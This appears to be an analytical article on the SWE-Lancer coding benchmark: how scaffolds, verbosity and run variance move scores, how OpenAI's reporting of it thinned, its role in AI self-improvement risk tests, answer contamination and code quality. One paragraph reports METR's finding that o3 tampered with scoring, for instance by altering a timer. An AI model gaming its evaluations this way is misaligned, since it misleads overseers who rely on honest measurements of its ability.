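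Scaffolds can make a similar difference. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, changing the software and advice around one model moved its pass rate by ten points. OpenAI does not describe the scaffold behind the scores on its launch pages. It has changed scaffolds on other tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, where it used one for models before o3-mini and another from o3-mini onwards.

Even the length of a model's answers can affect its score. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the models at a higher "verbosity" than customers could select. For the launch announcement on the same day, it measured GPT-5's SWE-bench score at the ordinary setting. OpenAI warns that such changes can shift results, so a system card and a launch page may give different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

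Small differences in the table are also too unreliable to rank models by. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about three tasks, and OpenAI warned of "significant variance between runs" when it tested GPT-5. Newer models don't always score higher, either. GPT-5.2 came out three weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but scored five points lower. GPT-5.2-Codex also scored lower than Max, which suggests that the drop isn't just because GPT-5.2 is a general model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex did better than Max on a test of replicating AI research papers but worse on one based on data-science competitions.

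The fairest comparison is between the last three models, because OpenAI published their scores together and ran them at the same effort level. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 13 to 14 more tasks than GPT-5.2, a lead of 6.8 percentage points. All three models scored between 55.6% and 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles SWE-bench Verified but is harder and covers four programming languages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.2 by 15 points. The size of its lead in programming therefore depends heavily on the test.

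OpenAI's later figures also cover only its own models. Anthropic had the best model at launch, but we can't tell from these figures how long it kept that lead.

### Fewer numbers with each release

At launch, OpenAI reported pass rates and dollars earned for both kinds of task, and it still reported on both kinds in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement for developers listed dollars earned for coding tasks only: $112,000 for GPT-5, $86,000 for o3, $75,000 for GPT-5 mini and $34,000 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 earned 30% more than o3, but OpenAI did not give the total value of the coding tasks, so readers could not tell what share of the available money each model earned.

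The system card published on the same day gave only SWE-Lancer's pass rate on coding tasks and omitted dollar figures, the benchmark's most distinctive feature. OpenAI's launch pages in November 2025 and February 2026, both less than a year after the benchmark's release, also gave only the pass rate.

Reporting only a pass rate is partly an improvement, since pass rates are less noisy than dollar totals, and leaving out manager scores is not much of a loss for anyone interested in coding ability. But without dollar totals, readers can't tell which tasks GPT-5.3-Codex failed. The 19% it failed could be a random selection, or it could include most of the large features that took freelancers weeks. An employer would draw very different conclusions in the two cases.

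OpenAI then began leaving the benchmark out altogether. SWE-Lancer was in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 but not in the one for GPT-5.2-Codex. In February 2026, it was on the launch page for GPT-5.3-Codex but not in that model's system card. A month later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 with coding results from SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 but not from SWE-Lancer, which is also missing from the GPT-5.4 system card.

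The 81.4% result is from early 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it calls "the best model for software engineering to date", so current models could probably score higher.

### A sign of whether AI could speed up AI research

OpenAI used SWE-Lancer both to advertise its models and as one of its Preparedness Framework tests for "AI self-improvement". This is the risk that models could do much of the work of building better models, which could make AI progress far too fast for people to manage safely. A model reaches the "High" level in this category if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer.

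OpenAI judged the SWE-Lancer results together with those of other tests because fixing bugs in an expenses app is very different from doing AI research. The table gives o3's results from April 2025, but uses the SWE-Lancer figure that OpenAI later recalculated.

| Test | What the model had to do | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI interview questions | Solve 18 short programming problems | Nearly perfect |
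| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in open-source Python projects | 71% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete Expensify's coding jobs | 55% |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff had made to its code | 44% |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers from scratch | 18% |

The SWE-bench and SWE-Lancer results come from versions of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, o3 generally did well on small, already defined problems and badly on long, open-ended work. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini could competently do well-specified coding tasks, that these tasks were much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant, and that neither model reached High.

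OpenAI reached the same verdict on GPT-5, which it said showed modest improvement across all the self-improvement tests. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that can operate a web browser, scored higher than GPT-5 on SWE-Lancer in GPT-5's system card. On another test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model at the time. That test has 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and experiment records and has to explain what went wrong.

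By early 2026, GPT-5.2-Codex had completed 76% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks but only 8.33% of OpenAI-Proof Q&A. That 8.33% was still the record when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI ruled out a High rating in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

METR's tests also suggest that a large gain on SWE-Lancer can come with only a small gain in a model's ability to work independently. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% chance of completing the task. Its estimate was 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with wide margins of error. METR thought that even a model with an estimate of 20 hours would not make AI researchers ten times faster.

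SWE-Lancer was more useful for judging whether AI could replace research engineers when models scored poorly on it. A model that can't fix a bug from a clear description is very unlikely to replace a research engineer, so a low score was reassuring. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could do the job, because an engineer also has to decide what to build, design experiments and notice problems that nobody has reported.

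This may be why OpenAI dropped the benchmark from its self-improvement tests, although its system cards give no reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes Monorepo-Bench, in which a model reproduces changes to a large internal codebase and has to pass hidden tests. It resembles SWE-Lancer in format, but the work is closer to what OpenAI's engineers do, and the answers are not on the public web.

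### When the answers are public

Anyone can look up the answers to SWE-Lancer, because the freelancers' proposals and the final code fixes are public. For a manager task, the job's page also shows which proposal was chosen. A model with web access could search for the issue's title and copy the solution.

OpenAI acknowledged this risk in the o3 card. It inspected runs by hand and found that its models at the time did not use browsing to search for solutions to specific tasks, but it does not report how many runs it inspected. The dollar results fit this finding, because the release version of o3 earned more without web access than the browsing version did with it.

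That check covered models from spring 2025, and a later model might be better at finding solutions or might come across one while looking for something else. OpenAI does not say whether models could browse during its SWE-Lancer run for GPT-5, although it specifies no browsing for PaperBench. Since the July 2025 revision, testers can disconnect the model from the internet, which solves this part of the problem.

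Models can also cheat without looking anything up. METR found that o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 1% of its attempts at METR's tasks. On one task, which was to speed up a piece of code, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer to show an implausibly short time. Given the weakness Zhu and colleagues found in the public version of SWE-Lancer, anyone publishing a score from it should read some of the successful runs.

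Disconnecting a model from the internet does not help if it learned the answers in training. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that the leading models had done so for some of that benchmark's problems. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Expensify's fixes had been public for at least a year, and OpenAI had published the Diamond tasks, including their tests. The highest-scoring models therefore had the most opportunity to see the answers.

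Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex probably had nearly as much exposure to the tasks as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, yet Max scored almost 14 points higher. Models also improved on programming tests drawn from other sources. Still, contamination could easily raise a score by a few points, and several models in OpenAI's results are only that far apart.

The SWE-bench audit is also a reason to be careful about the tasks that models still fail. It found roughly 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the benchmark. All of them were problems that o3 had trouble with, and flawed problems are more likely to be in that group because even a correct fix may fail.

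GPT-5.3-Codex failed about 37 of SWE-Lancer's 198 coding tasks. If SWE-Lancer had the same share of flawed tasks as SWE-bench Verified, about 32 would be flawed, and they could account for most of those failures. SWE-Lancer probably has a smaller share because its tests were specially written, although OpenAI's reviews did not prevent the faults that led to the 2025 revision.

No one seems to have audited SWE-Lancer in a similar way. The weakness that Zhu and colleagues found is separate from whether models remember the repairs or whether individual tests reject good code. An audit could begin with the tasks that the best models fail, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench did. To measure contamination, researchers could compare a model's pass rate on jobs that Expensify posted after its training ended with its pass rate on older jobs of similar difficulty. Paying engineers to write new end-to-end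 tests for these jobs would be expensive, but this comparison would be the most direct way to measure how much of a score comes from memory.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Even with perfect tests and no contamination, a passing repair can be bad code. It might copy the same fix into several files, ignore the project's conventions or make the next change harder. Expensify's reviewers can send such code back to the freelancer, but SWE-Lancer gives it full credit as long as the app behaves correctly.

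Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, applies a stricter standard in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It grades a model's change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. An older model scored 81.4% on SWE-Lancer. Some of the gap may be because FrontierCode's tasks are harder, but a model that passes four-fifths of SWE-Lancer's tests could still be writing a lot of code that a maintainer would reject.
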